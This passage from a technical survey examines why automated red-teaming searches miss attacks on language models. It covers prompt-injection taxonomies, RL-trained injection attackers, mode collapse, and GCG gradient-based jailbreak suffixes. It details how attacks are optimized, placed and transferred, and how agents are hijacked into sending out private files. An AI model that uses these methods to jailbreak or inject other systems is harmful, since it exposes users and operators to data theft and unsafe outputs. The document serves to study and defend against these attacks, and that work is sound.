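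The list includes meaningless strings, but that barely helps the search find one that works. Damianakis and Psounis note that AutoPI reproduces this technique only "in *shape*". The generator can write something that looks like random characters, but a suffix that works against a particular model is a very specific string, and the generator has no information about which one. A token search gets that information from the target's gradients. A few lines of invented noise therefore shouldn't count as having tried the technique.

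AutoPI also asks for one sub-technique at a time, although real injections usually combine several. In *SoK*, the median template from 13 public benchmarks used three techniques from two classes. The generator again doesn't strictly follow its instructions, and a successful sweep line shows 2.1 sub-techniques on average, compared with five or six in the rivals' injections.

A search over combinations of sub-techniques is easy to specify but takes a lot of compute. The sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs, the 374,660 triples counted earlier, and more than six billion sets of six. At AutoPI's rate of about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, a scenario that resisted every pair would take 1.4 GPU-hours to search, and one that resisted every triple would take 62. Searching the triples for all 949 AgentDojo scenarios could take almost seven GPU-years. A practical search could try only some of these combinations.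 Existing attacks offer some guidance on which to try, since 77% of the benchmark templates draw on only one or two classes.

Some omissions result from the taxonomy's scope. PIAtlas classifies how an attacker constructs the text but not its delivery, meaning where the text sits and how it reaches the model. AutoPI leaves delivery to the benchmark. Yet when *SoK* analyzed 13 publicly disclosed incidents, delivery was the decisive technique in many of them, such as hiding an instruction in an HTML comment. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise exclude multi-turn attacks and injections through outside data.

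The renderer can also fail to produce an attack from a technique that is on the list. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's generator returned no usable line for 24% of the full run's sweep attempts, because it declined some of the attackers' goals.

### The recombination hypothesis

A short list of techniques would be less of a problem if attackers rarely invented new ones. Dabas and colleagues examined this idea for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, cite that work as showing that later attacks often reuse and recombine earlier strategies. Damianakis and Psounis cite it for the finding that models resist unseen jailbreaks better when the same amount of training data covers more skills.

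Dabas and colleagues used dictionary learning. In general, this method represents each example as a vector $a$ and looks for shared components $d_1, \dots, d_m$ such that

$$a \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } c_j = 0.$$

If components learned from old attacks can closely reproduce a new one, the new attack is a recombination in this sense. A large remainder suggests a new ingredient. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attacking model for successful attacks that its dictionary does not explain.

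PIAtlas offers separate evidence for the hypothesis. *SoK* compares it with 44 earlier classification schemes, which contain 1,488 categories. Of these, 779 fit at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. Attacks that looked new when they appeared also fit the six classes. For example, gradual escalation over many turns counts as the "commitment" technique from social engineering.

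This is less impressive than it sounds, because the classes are very broad. Every injection contains an instruction, so an annotator who finds nothing else in an injection assigns it to instruction manipulation, and no injection can fall outside the six classes. A finer list gives a harder test, but the finer entries are the ones *SoK* expects to keep growing.

A taxonomy can also have a class for an attack that a search over its classes is very unlikely to produce. *SoK* usually classifies gradient-optimized suffixes as meaningless strings, but AutoPI, working from that same entry, has almost no chance of writing such a suffix. A component search needs a way to generate text from a label, which a taxonomy doesn't provide just by classifying existing texts correctly.

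The larger difficulty is that past attacks are only a sample of what attackers will try. Suppose a dictionary explains all of the next 100 attacks that researchers publish. If a share $p$ of attacks fell outside it, the chance of seeing no exception would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3%. If the 100 were a random sample of everything attackers will try, one could be fairly confident that exceptions make up less than about 3% of attacks, but a single exception may still be enough to break a model.

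They are also not a random sample, because people build on published attacks and change methods when a defence blocks the usual ones. In a public competition against a defended email assistant, 69% of the sampled attack templates used obfuscation, compared with 5% of benchmark templates. Those attackers stayed within the six classes, which fits the hypothesis, but a forecast based on the benchmarks would have badly underestimated their use of obfuscation. PIAtlas can also be slow to add a new mechanism, because a new class must recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents.

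*SoK* accepts most of this, calling the coverage of its classes "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee". The evidence supports starting a search with listed techniques, which are comparatively likely to succeed. It supports combining them even more strongly, because if new attacks are recombinations, a search that requests one technique at a time is unlikely to find them. It doesn't support treating a failed sweep as a sign that the model is safe.

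A search confined to the list is also a poor way to find out what the list lacks. PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo did not have to follow PIAtlas, so comparing their successful injections with the list could have helped show what was missing. But Damianakis and Psounis labeled those injections by giving a language model the 132 entries and asking which ones were present, so the labels could not record anything else the injections contained.

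## Attacks written freely by a language model

In a free-form search, an attacking language model writes each candidate message $x$ instead of choosing from a fixed list, so no attack is excluded because a list omits it. The model samples $x$ from a distribution $\pi_\phi(x \mid h)$, where $\phi$ is the attacker's weights and $h$ is its full prompt, containing the goal, any instructions, and usually a record of earlier attempts and the target's replies. A prompted attacker keeps $\phi$ fixed and improves by adding failed attempts to $h$. A trained attacker changes $\phi$ so that messages like the successful ones become more probable.

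### Revising from feedback

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method from 2023, is about the simplest prompted attacker. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and a judge model scores how far the reply meets the goal. PAIR adds the message, reply and score to the attacker's prompt, and the attacker then revises the message. PAIR runs several of these conversations in parallel and stops when one succeeds.

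Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several rewrites of each message where PAIR tries one. To test defences against prompt injection, He and colleagues run TAP with three rewrites of each surviving message, keep at most eight messages per round, and stop after five rounds or about 250 attempts. TAP prunes twice in each round. Before running the target, it discards rewrites that have drifted from the goal, which saves queries. Afterwards, it keeps only the messages whose replies the judge scored highest. This second pruning can cause a practical miss, because a discarded message might have worked after one more rewrite.

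Revision of this kind still works against models that largely resist fixed tricks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that adapted over repeated attempts caused most of the failures, while fixed obfuscation had almost stopped working.

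### Training the attacker

TAP starts from scratch on each task and can need hundreds of runs of the target. A developer who wants thousands of attacks to train on will usually train one attacker for all tasks instead, by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer and PISmith, two such attackers for prompt injection, both use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each malicious task, the attacker writes a group of $G$ injections, and the target runs once on each. The reward is

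$$r_{\mathrm{atk}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the target carries out the injected task,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

GRPO then compares each injection with the rest of its group. If $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the advantage of an injection is

$$A = \frac{r_{\mathrm{atk}} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training raises the probability of injections with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If $k$ of the $G$ injections succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. PISmith uses groups of 16, so a lone success has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each of eight successes. A rare success therefore changes the attacker a lot. But if all 16 injections fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

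### Almost nothing excluded, a great deal missed

A language model writes a string $x = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole string is a product:

$$\pi_\phi(x \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\phi(t_i \mid h, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The model never gives a token zero probability, so in principle the attacker can write any string. In practice, many developers sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which sets the probability of the rest to zero, and every attacker has a maximum output length. These settings create structural misses, though the designer can remove most of them by changing a parameter.

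An attack that a language model could write may still be too improbable to find. By the earlier formula for random search, $B$ independent attempts all miss an attack of probability $q$ with probability $(1-q)^B$. If the attacker gives each token of a random-looking 20-token suffix a probability of at most 1/128,000, as in a uniform choice from a 128,000-token vocabulary, then $q$ is at most about $10^{-102}$. A 20-token English sentence with an average probability of 0.2 per token has $q \approx 10^{-14}$, which is also too small for random search if only that exact sentence works. However, the exact wording is seldom required. A persuasive story works in an enormous number of wordings, and the search needs only one of them, so their probabilities add up. Optimized suffixes have far fewer working variants, which is why defences that randomly alter the input do comparatively well against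 them.

Feedback could raise $q$, but a text reply gives it little to work with here. If 15 of the 20 tokens are right and the target still refuses, the refusal doesn't reveal which five to change. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, and many versions of it add a penalty that pulls the attacker back towards ordinary text. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the penalized objective as

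$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x)$ is the expected probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the target's reply is harmful, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an ordinary language model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker has moved away from it. The best possible attacker under this objective is

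$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Because $r$ lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one string against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. The random-looking suffix started $10^{88}$ times less likely than the English sentence, so training could make the two equally likely only if $\beta$ were below 0.005. Yun and colleagues include the penalty because they want attacks that a person can read. An attacker trained without it does not have this limit, but it still learns only from strings it has drawn.

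The attacker could copy out a working suffix if someone pasted it into its prompt, but, like AutoPI's generator, it has no information about which string to write.

In practice, a search can also miss readable attacks if they use a strategy the attacker rarely proposes. If the attacker tries a strategy once in 1,000 attempts on average, a run of 250 attempts has a 78% chance of never trying it. At once in 100 attempts, the chance falls to 8%. These figures assume independent attempts, so they are only rough guides for a search that learns from its failures. An attacker may also avoid a strategy because of its own safety training. He et al. ran TAP with models whose refusal behaviour had been removed, because a safety-trained attacker often refuses to write injections at all.

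### Mode collapse

Reinforcement learning tends to make rare strategies rarer. Suppose strategy A breaks the target in 80% of tasks and strategy B in 40%, and the attacker uses each half the time. In a large group, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so attempts with A have an average advantage of $+0.41$ and attempts with B an average of $-0.41$. Training therefore pushes B out, even though B may work in some tasks where A fails. Researchers call it mode collapse when an attacker ends up writing variations on a few successful attacks.

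The obvious fix is to reward the attacker for variety, and both RL-Hammer and PISmith try versions of this. PISmith adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of each next token uncertain. But it shrinks the bonus once the average reward passes a threshold, so the pressure to explore weakens once the attacker has found something that works. RL-Hammer tested rewards for injections that share few word sequences or lie far apart according to a text-embedding model. It reports that the attacker could earn these rewards while keeping the same underlying attack, by changing capital letters and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front.

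Diversity bonuses that compare the text of attacks can reward an attacker for exploiting the same weakness repeatedly in different words. An injection that asks for a bank transfer and one that asks for a forwarded email share few words, even if both work by pretending that the user's task is already finished. The account numbers and addresses dominate the comparison, so the two injections look different.

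Yun and colleagues found a similar problem in attackers that look for harmful requests. One earlier approach, based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), trains the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing reward. In principle, strategy B would then keep a share proportional to its reward, but the attacker learns the proportions only from prompts it has come across, and the easy ones displace the others. The three GFlowNet prompts that Yun and colleagues print as examples all reword one request, for ways to find out where somebody lives.

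### PIPETTE: more successful attacks, a weaker defence

Mode collapse would matter little if the extra successes improved training, so He and colleagues tested whether they do. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith for 250 steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. They saved every successful injection and trained the target to resist them, once by supervised fine-tuning (imitating the actions it takes when there is no injection) and once by reinforcement learning.

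PISmith looked like a much better attacker than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the task pairs at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, even though RL-Hammer wrote twice as many injections per step (128 versus 64). On the Llama model the two were close, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

He and colleagues then attacked the trained models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using TAP, a genetic search, and ChatInject (a set of prewritten injections that imitate chat formatting). The table shows the best attack's success rate against each model, with the number of broken cases in brackets. PIPETTE-Red is He and colleagues' own attacker.

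| Source of the training attacks | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Llama, reinforcement learning | Llama, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% (11) | 15.0% (6) | 25.0% (10) | 15.0% (6) |
| PISmith | 47.5% (19) | 12.5% (5) | 27.5% (11) | 20.0% (8) |
| PIPETTE-Red | 20.0% (8) | 2.5% (1) | 10.0% (4) | 5.0% (2) |

In three of the four settings, PISmith's larger collection left the model easier to hijack than RL-Hammer's did, but two of the four differences are a single case each and a third is two cases. Only the gap between 19 and 11 is large, and chance alone could plausibly have produced it. A simple significance test that treats the cases as independent gives that gap a p-value of roughly 6% to 11%, depending on the version of the test. The results show no visible gain in robustness from twice the attack success, and they are weak evidence that it did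 harm.

The 40 cases were also chosen to be hard. TAP and the genetic search each use around 250 runs per case, so He and colleagues tested them on pairs where a prewritten injection had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, preferring those where the agent had also finished the user's task. The 47.5% rate on these cases is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would fail across the whole benchmark.

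To check whether the attackers had collapsed, He and colleagues compared the strategies behind their injections. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, and dictionary learning, which *Adversarial Déjà Vu* applied to jailbreaks, identifies 32 shared components. Another language model then grades how completely the closest components account for a new injection $x$. The grade, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the explainability score $\mathrm{ES}(D, x)$ for dictionary $D$.

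If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, a dictionary built from its collected attacks should account for more of other people's attacks as the collection grows. With RL-Hammer's injections, the average score on ChatInject levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for the Llama model. With PISmith's, it stayed flat or declined after the first two measurements. Both collections kept growing, but the new attacks repeated earlier strategies.

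PIPETTE-Red puts this score into the reward. Besides the usual reward for success and a small one for correct formatting, the attacker earns

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}} = r_{\mathrm{atk}} \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{ES}(D, x)\big).$$

An injection earns the bonus only if it succeeds and the dictionary does not fully account for it. Without the factor $r_{\mathrm{atk}}$, the attacker could get the bonus by writing broken text.

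The dictionary also has to change during training. The attacker could find a single new strategy and repeat it forever if the dictionary were fixed, or cycle back to strategies it had dropped if the dictionary were built only from recent attacks. PIPETTE-Red therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding new ones only from injections that score below 0.5. It normalizes each kind of reward within the group before adding them, since otherwise the all-or-nothing success reward could outweigh the smoother bonus.

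With this reward, the dictionaries scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on ChatInject, and the trained models had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. PIPETTE-Red also had the most successes, so on the Llama model, where it broke 41.07% of pairs, the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of volume. The comparison is cleaner on Qwen3-4B, where PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of pairs, barely more than PISmith, and collected 8,299 injections to PISmith's 7,132. After reinforcement learning, the best test attack still hijacked the model in only 8 of the 40 cases with PIPETTE-Red, compared with 19 with PISmith.

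PIPETTE has a defensive half as well, because training on attacks often makes an agent worse at its normal work. On clean tasks, fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the Llama model's completion rate from 40.21% to 15.46%. PIPETTE's defender learns to check in its reasoning whether a tool's output contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also gets a reward for each token,

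$$r_{\mathrm{tok}} = \log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{a note to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{a note to obey it})},$$

which tells it where in a long run it went wrong. The completion rates after this training were 64.95% for Qwen3-4B, up from 61.86%, and 41.24% for Llama.

The full system worked well on larger models. On the same 40 cases, it reduced TAP's success rate against Qwen3.6-27B from 40% to 2.5%, and the genetic search's from 70% to 5%. SecOPD, a rival defence, reduced them to 15% and 30%. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the full system reduced the genetic search's success rate from 92.5% to 10%.

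These low numbers may also include practical misses. The model that wrote the attacks for both searches had only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might break more cases. The results on SecOPD show how misleading a weak test can be. Five kinds of prewritten attack succeeded against it only 0.52% of the time on average over a broader set of 420 cases, but the genetic search broke 12 of the 40 hard ones. He and colleagues also haven't checked the grader against human labels, and they don't claim that poor coverage is the only reason PISmith's attacks made worse training data.

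A more basic limit is that the bonus is zero until an injection succeeds. It can keep the attacker from abandoning a rare strategy that works, but it can't guide the attacker to one it has never tried.

### Retraining the target

Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, keeps the reward the same and changes the target. The attacker trains for a fixed number of steps against the current target, and the search saves every prompt that the toxicity classifier scores above a threshold. The search then instructs the target to refuse each saved prompt and fine-tunes it to give those refusals without the instruction. Finally, it resets the attacker to its original weights, clears its memory of past rewards, and starts again against the fine-tuned target. The attacker's earlier strategy no longer earns a reward, so a different one becomes the best available.

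The reset is needed because a collapsed attacker might hardly ever write B by then, and it can't be rewarded for a strategy it never writes. A fresh copy of the language model still writes B at its original rate. The developer then trains a final target on the prompts from all rounds together, so that the last round doesn't dominate.

To compare attackers, Yun and colleagues trained a separate target on each attacker's prompts, then tested each target against the other attacker's prompts. Prompts from the plain GFlowNet attacker worked 0.07% of the time against the target trained with Active Attacks, while Active Attacks prompts worked 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained target. The extra rounds in Active Attacks added only 6% to the training time. Across four small targets and a range of attackers, targets withstood an average of 91.0% of attacks after training on GFlowNet prompts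 and 99.7% after Active Attacks. Training on prompts from a reinforcement learner with a novelty bonus gave 82.9%, hardly better than the 81.5% from a simple one without the bonus.

That is a large improvement, but all these attackers write fairly ordinary text, and the same kind of classifier decides what counts as harmful. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how the target handles strange strings, or harms that the classifier doesn't recognize. Retraining also changes the model that the search is testing. If the target learns to refuse a whole topic after seeing a few prompts about it, the attacker will never discover the other ways the original model failed on that topic. This is a problem for anyone auditing the original model, though it may not matter to a developer who wants a safer one.

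An attacker may also be unable to learn if the target becomes too strong. He et al. ran only one round of attack and defence, partly because a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to start learning. With GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail completely. The classifier in Active Attacks gives a probability instead of a yes or no, so the attacker can still learn something from a reply that is only slightly more harmful than the others.

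### GPT-Red and Anvil

OpenAI's GPT-Red also trained alongside the models it attacked, a varied group of defenders that earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working. OpenAI used about as much computation on this training as on some of its largest post-training runs.

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI, which named it "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 must have had this weakness before GPT-Red found it. The attacks are plain text, so any earlier free-form search could in principle have written them. Earlier searches missed them because the attackers were weaker, not because the representation excluded them.

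GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside the training environments. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. In ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 instructed to attack, and used fewer tokens. Special training therefore improves attacks beyond what a capable general model achieves with instructions alone.

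Anthropic's Anvil, by contrast, relies mainly on Claude's general abilities. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks autonomously and design better safeguards. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported Anthropic's results in November in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Many independent Claude sessions attack in parallel and adjust to the target's replies, and researchers can suggest starting strategies. Anthropic tested Anvil on eight biosecurity questions against three generations of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied with them in the other.

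Anvil also beat Anthropic's best earlier system, completing 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks compared with 75 on a similar budget. Some of that gain comes from better tools. The older system could rewind a conversation but could not probe the classifiers' scores, which an outside attacker may not see either. Anvil usually succeeded more often with a stronger Claude model. When the attacking model's own safeguards were switched on, they blocked 97% of its sessions, most at the first request.

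### Whether stronger attackers shrink the practical misses

A better writer can make strategies that attackers already use more effective. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of attacks by Anvil and by human testers into 54 groups of strategies. Both sides had used 30 of the groups, and Anvil scored higher on average in 21 of those, according to 凤凰网. A weaker attacker may miss a vulnerability in practice because it carries out the right strategy badly, and a better writer can fix this.

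Of the remaining 24 groups, 18 appeared only in the human attacks and six only in Anvil's. So although Anvil won nearly every pairing on severity, its attacks covered only 36 of the 54 strategies, while the human attacks covered 48. People had typed all 18 of the strategies Anvil missed, so its representation didn't prevent it from writing them. Some may have fallen outside the sample. The 18 were also less effective on the whole, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's six, but they could still matter after a developer has blocked the more effective ones. AutoPI's rivals showed the same pattern, with high success rates from a narrow set of techniques.

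OpenAI has published success rates for GPT-Red but no comparable count of strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol's very low failure rate against GPT-Red can't substitute for that count, because it covers only the attacks that GPT-Red writes. An independent attacker that tends to write different attacks would be a better test, as in the swap that Yun and colleagues made. OpenAI does report that further scaling kept turning up new threats that broke existing models, which is good evidence that stronger attackers find more threats and that each earlier attacker had missed some.

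A better language model may be worse at producing attack strings that look nothing like text. Its probabilities sum to one, so the more it assigns to things people would write, the less it has left for everything else. An agent with a copy of the target's weights could get around this by writing a program that tests tokens one at a time and follows the gradients, but the attack would then be found by a token search that the language model only started.

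## Optimizing individual tokens with gradients

A token search can use the target's gradients to find strings that a language model would almost never write. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while an attacker can only swap whole tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to work around this mismatch.

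### How GCG chooses a swap

The attacker first picks a target reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$, usually an agreeable opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is the codeword". GCG then tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

where $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the target reply, and it grows as that reply becomes less likely. The opening repeats the request for a reason. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix which merely changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke, could also make the model say "Sure".

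To get a gradient, GCG writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list of $|\mathcal{V}|$ numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. The calculation still works if the list contains 0.99 in one place and 0.01 in another, although no text corresponds to that mixture. The loss therefore has a gradient $g_i$ with respect to the one-hot vector at position $i$, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at that position changes the loss by roughly

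$$g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}.$$

For a suffix of 20 tokens and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, one backward pass through the model gives all 640,000 of these estimates. Computing the exact losses would take about 640,000 runs. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step of GCG goes as follows:

1. It calculates the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient entries, for a total of 5,120 swaps.
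3. It draws 512 of those swaps at random and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
4. It keeps the best of the 512 new strings, even if the old string was better, and starts again.

### A step with five tokens

The exact test matters because the linear estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, each embedding is a single number, and the suffix has one position. A suffix token with embedding $w$ gives a loss of $1 + (w-1)^2$. The current token is "lamp", with $w = 0$. The slope there is $-2$, so the gradient entry for a token with embedding $w$ is $-2w$.

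| Token | Embedding $w$ | Gradient entry | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| moss | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| drum | 1.5 | −3 | −1 | 1.25 |
| kite | 4 | −8 | −6 | 10 |
| fern | −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The gradient ranks "kite" first, with a predicted loss of −6, even though this kind of loss can't be negative. "Kite" is actually the worst of the five tokens and would cut the probability of the target reply from about 14% to 0.005%. The prediction is wrong because the slope is accurate only close to "lamp", and "kite" is far away.

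With a shortlist of two, GCG tests "kite" and "drum" and keeps "drum", which is an improvement. The best token, "moss", is not on the shortlist. At "drum" the slope is $+1$, so the next shortlist contains "fern" and "lamp", and GCG keeps "lamp". It then alternates between "lamp" and "drum" forever without testing "moss". This is a practical miss, since "moss" was in the reachable set. A shortlist of three would have included "moss" both times.

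A loop this simple is unlikely with 20 positions and random draws, but the real shortlist contains only 0.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary at each position, so it can leave out good swaps in the same way.

Small changes to this procedure can have large effects. AutoPrompt (2020) builds its shortlist from the same kind of gradient, but it picks one position per step and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 20 tokens and the same number of tests, and asked them to make the model Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25, while two methods that optimize continuous vectors and then convert them to tokens succeeded on none. AutoPrompt and GCG can reach exactly the same inputs, so in at least 63 of its 75 misses, AutoPrompt failed to find a working input that it could have reached.

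### Strings that nobody would write

GCG does not favor likely text, so it can select a bracket followed by part of a Turkish word as readily as a sentence. Some of the strings it finds work on many requests. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would minimize the total loss over 25 harmful requests. Against Llama 2, that suffix also worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

Such strings are easy to spot. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tested attacks on Llama 2 behind a filter that rejects improbable text, set strictly enough to reject 5% of real users' prompts. GCG's success rate was 14%, compared with 38% for RAILS, the paper's own token search.

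A token search can also find readable attacks. RAILS starts from random noise, yet Nurlanov and colleagues found role play, imitation code and overriding instructions among the strings it produced. A component search's list could include all three. The target seems to affect how readable the result is. In *Claudini* (2026), suffixes against an adversarially trained model often contained recognizable instructions, while those against an ordinary safety classifier were mostly an unreadable mix of scripts and code.

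### Fixed slots and a single reply

GCG usually fills a fixed number of positions at the end of one message. A 20-token suffix has no room for a long story, so the search cannot find attacks that need one. Shorter attacks are less of a problem because the search can often fill the spare positions with tokens that have little effect. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes such tokens during the search. It cut one 30-token suffix to 18 tokens and the attack still worked, though the average reduction was at most 10.5%.

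The best suffix length also depends on the attacker's access to the target model. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model they were optimizing against, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models.

The position of the optimized tokens also matters, because a search over suffixes cannot reach prefixes. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either before or after the request. On a Qwen model, prefixes worked for 60% of requests and suffixes for 45%. On a Mistral model, prefixes worked for 71% and suffixes for 94%.

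Fixing this can take very little extra work. On Vicuna, strings optimized as prefixes succeeded on 83% of requests. When Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string at the end, without optimizing it further, the success rate rose to 99%. Trying both positions helped even more when they moved attacks between models. Strings optimized as suffixes on Llama 2 succeeded on Vicuna for 24% of requests when placed at the end, and for 73% when also tried at the start.

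Some implementations narrow the set further. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) forbids all non-ASCII tokens, following a common benchmark. This rule would have excluded the mixed-script suffixes in *Claudini*.

GCG is harder to apply to conversations because it needs the complete input to calculate the loss, and the attacker's second message follows a reply that the model hasn't written yet. The attacker can hold the earlier turns constant and optimize only the last message, but the search then can't find attacks that depend on special wording in several messages.

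GCG can also miss attacks that require an agent to make several tool calls. Suppose an injection in a document should make an agent look up a contact and then email that person a private file. The agent writes the lookup as a string of tokens, an outside program runs it, and the result comes back as new text. GCG can't compute gradients through the choice of tokens or the outside program, so it can't calculate how a change to the injection would affect the email. It can still optimize the injection to produce the first tool call, which works like any other target reply.

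The injection that causes the email may well fit in 20 tokens, so failing to find it is a practical miss. A search without gradients could test complete runs instead, but at AutoPI's rate of about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, GCG's 256,000 tests would take 43 GPU-hours for each scenario.

### Token sequences that no text produces

A token search can also find token sequences that an attacker can't produce by sending text. Suppose a tokenizer has entries for "mari", "gold" and "marigold", and the search puts "mari" next to "gold". The pair spells "marigold", which the tokenizer may turn into the single token. An attacker who can only send text then cannot deliver the two-token version, even if it breaks the model in the experiment.

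Standard GCG code checks for this by converting each candidate suffix to text and back to tokens, and it normally discards those whose tokens change. But it checks the suffix alone, so it misses tokens that merge across the border between the suffix and the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing robustness, checks the whole conversation instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this caught 2% more undeliverable candidates than the older filters. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were undeliverable.

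Counting such candidates as successes makes a model look weaker than it is. The candidates also use up the search's budget, and the same token-handling errors can make attacks fail that would otherwise work. Correcting these and related errors raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, without changing the model weights, requests or algorithm.

An attacker who can feed token IDs directly into a model can try inputs that a text-only attacker can't. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tests models against an attacker who keeps the text fixed and searches for an unusual way to split it into tokens. A search over text can't find these failures because the text never changes.

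### Failures the target reply leaves out

GCG's loss measures how likely one particular reply is, which is only a proxy for the failure the tester cares about. In an example that Nurlanov and colleagues print, Llama 2 begins with "Sure" but refuses in the same sentence. A model can also comply without using the target's words. If a suffix makes it answer "The word you want is marigold" when the target was "Sure, here is the codeword", the loss may stay high, causing GCG to discard the suffix, which is a scoring miss.

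Early tests also misjudged some attacks because of how they counted successes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 listed phrases, which included "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". An attack therefore counted as a failure if the model gave full instructions and then said they were illegal, but as a success if the model answered with nonsense that contained none of the phrases.

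RAILS gives an idea of how many working attacks a search discards when it selects by loss. It uses no gradients, and in each round it tries 1,024 random changes to its current string, computes the loss of each result and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The basic version submits only the final string. With a 20-token suffix and 250,000 tests, it succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama 2.

The full version saves every string it tries. It takes the 50 with the lowest loss and another 50 from random points in the run, generates a complete reply to each, and uses a judge model to pick out the strings that produced actually harmful replies. This raised the success rate to about 80%, or 77% without a stricter loss that RAILS also introduces. So in many of the cases where the basic version failed, the search had probably found a working suffix but not selected it.

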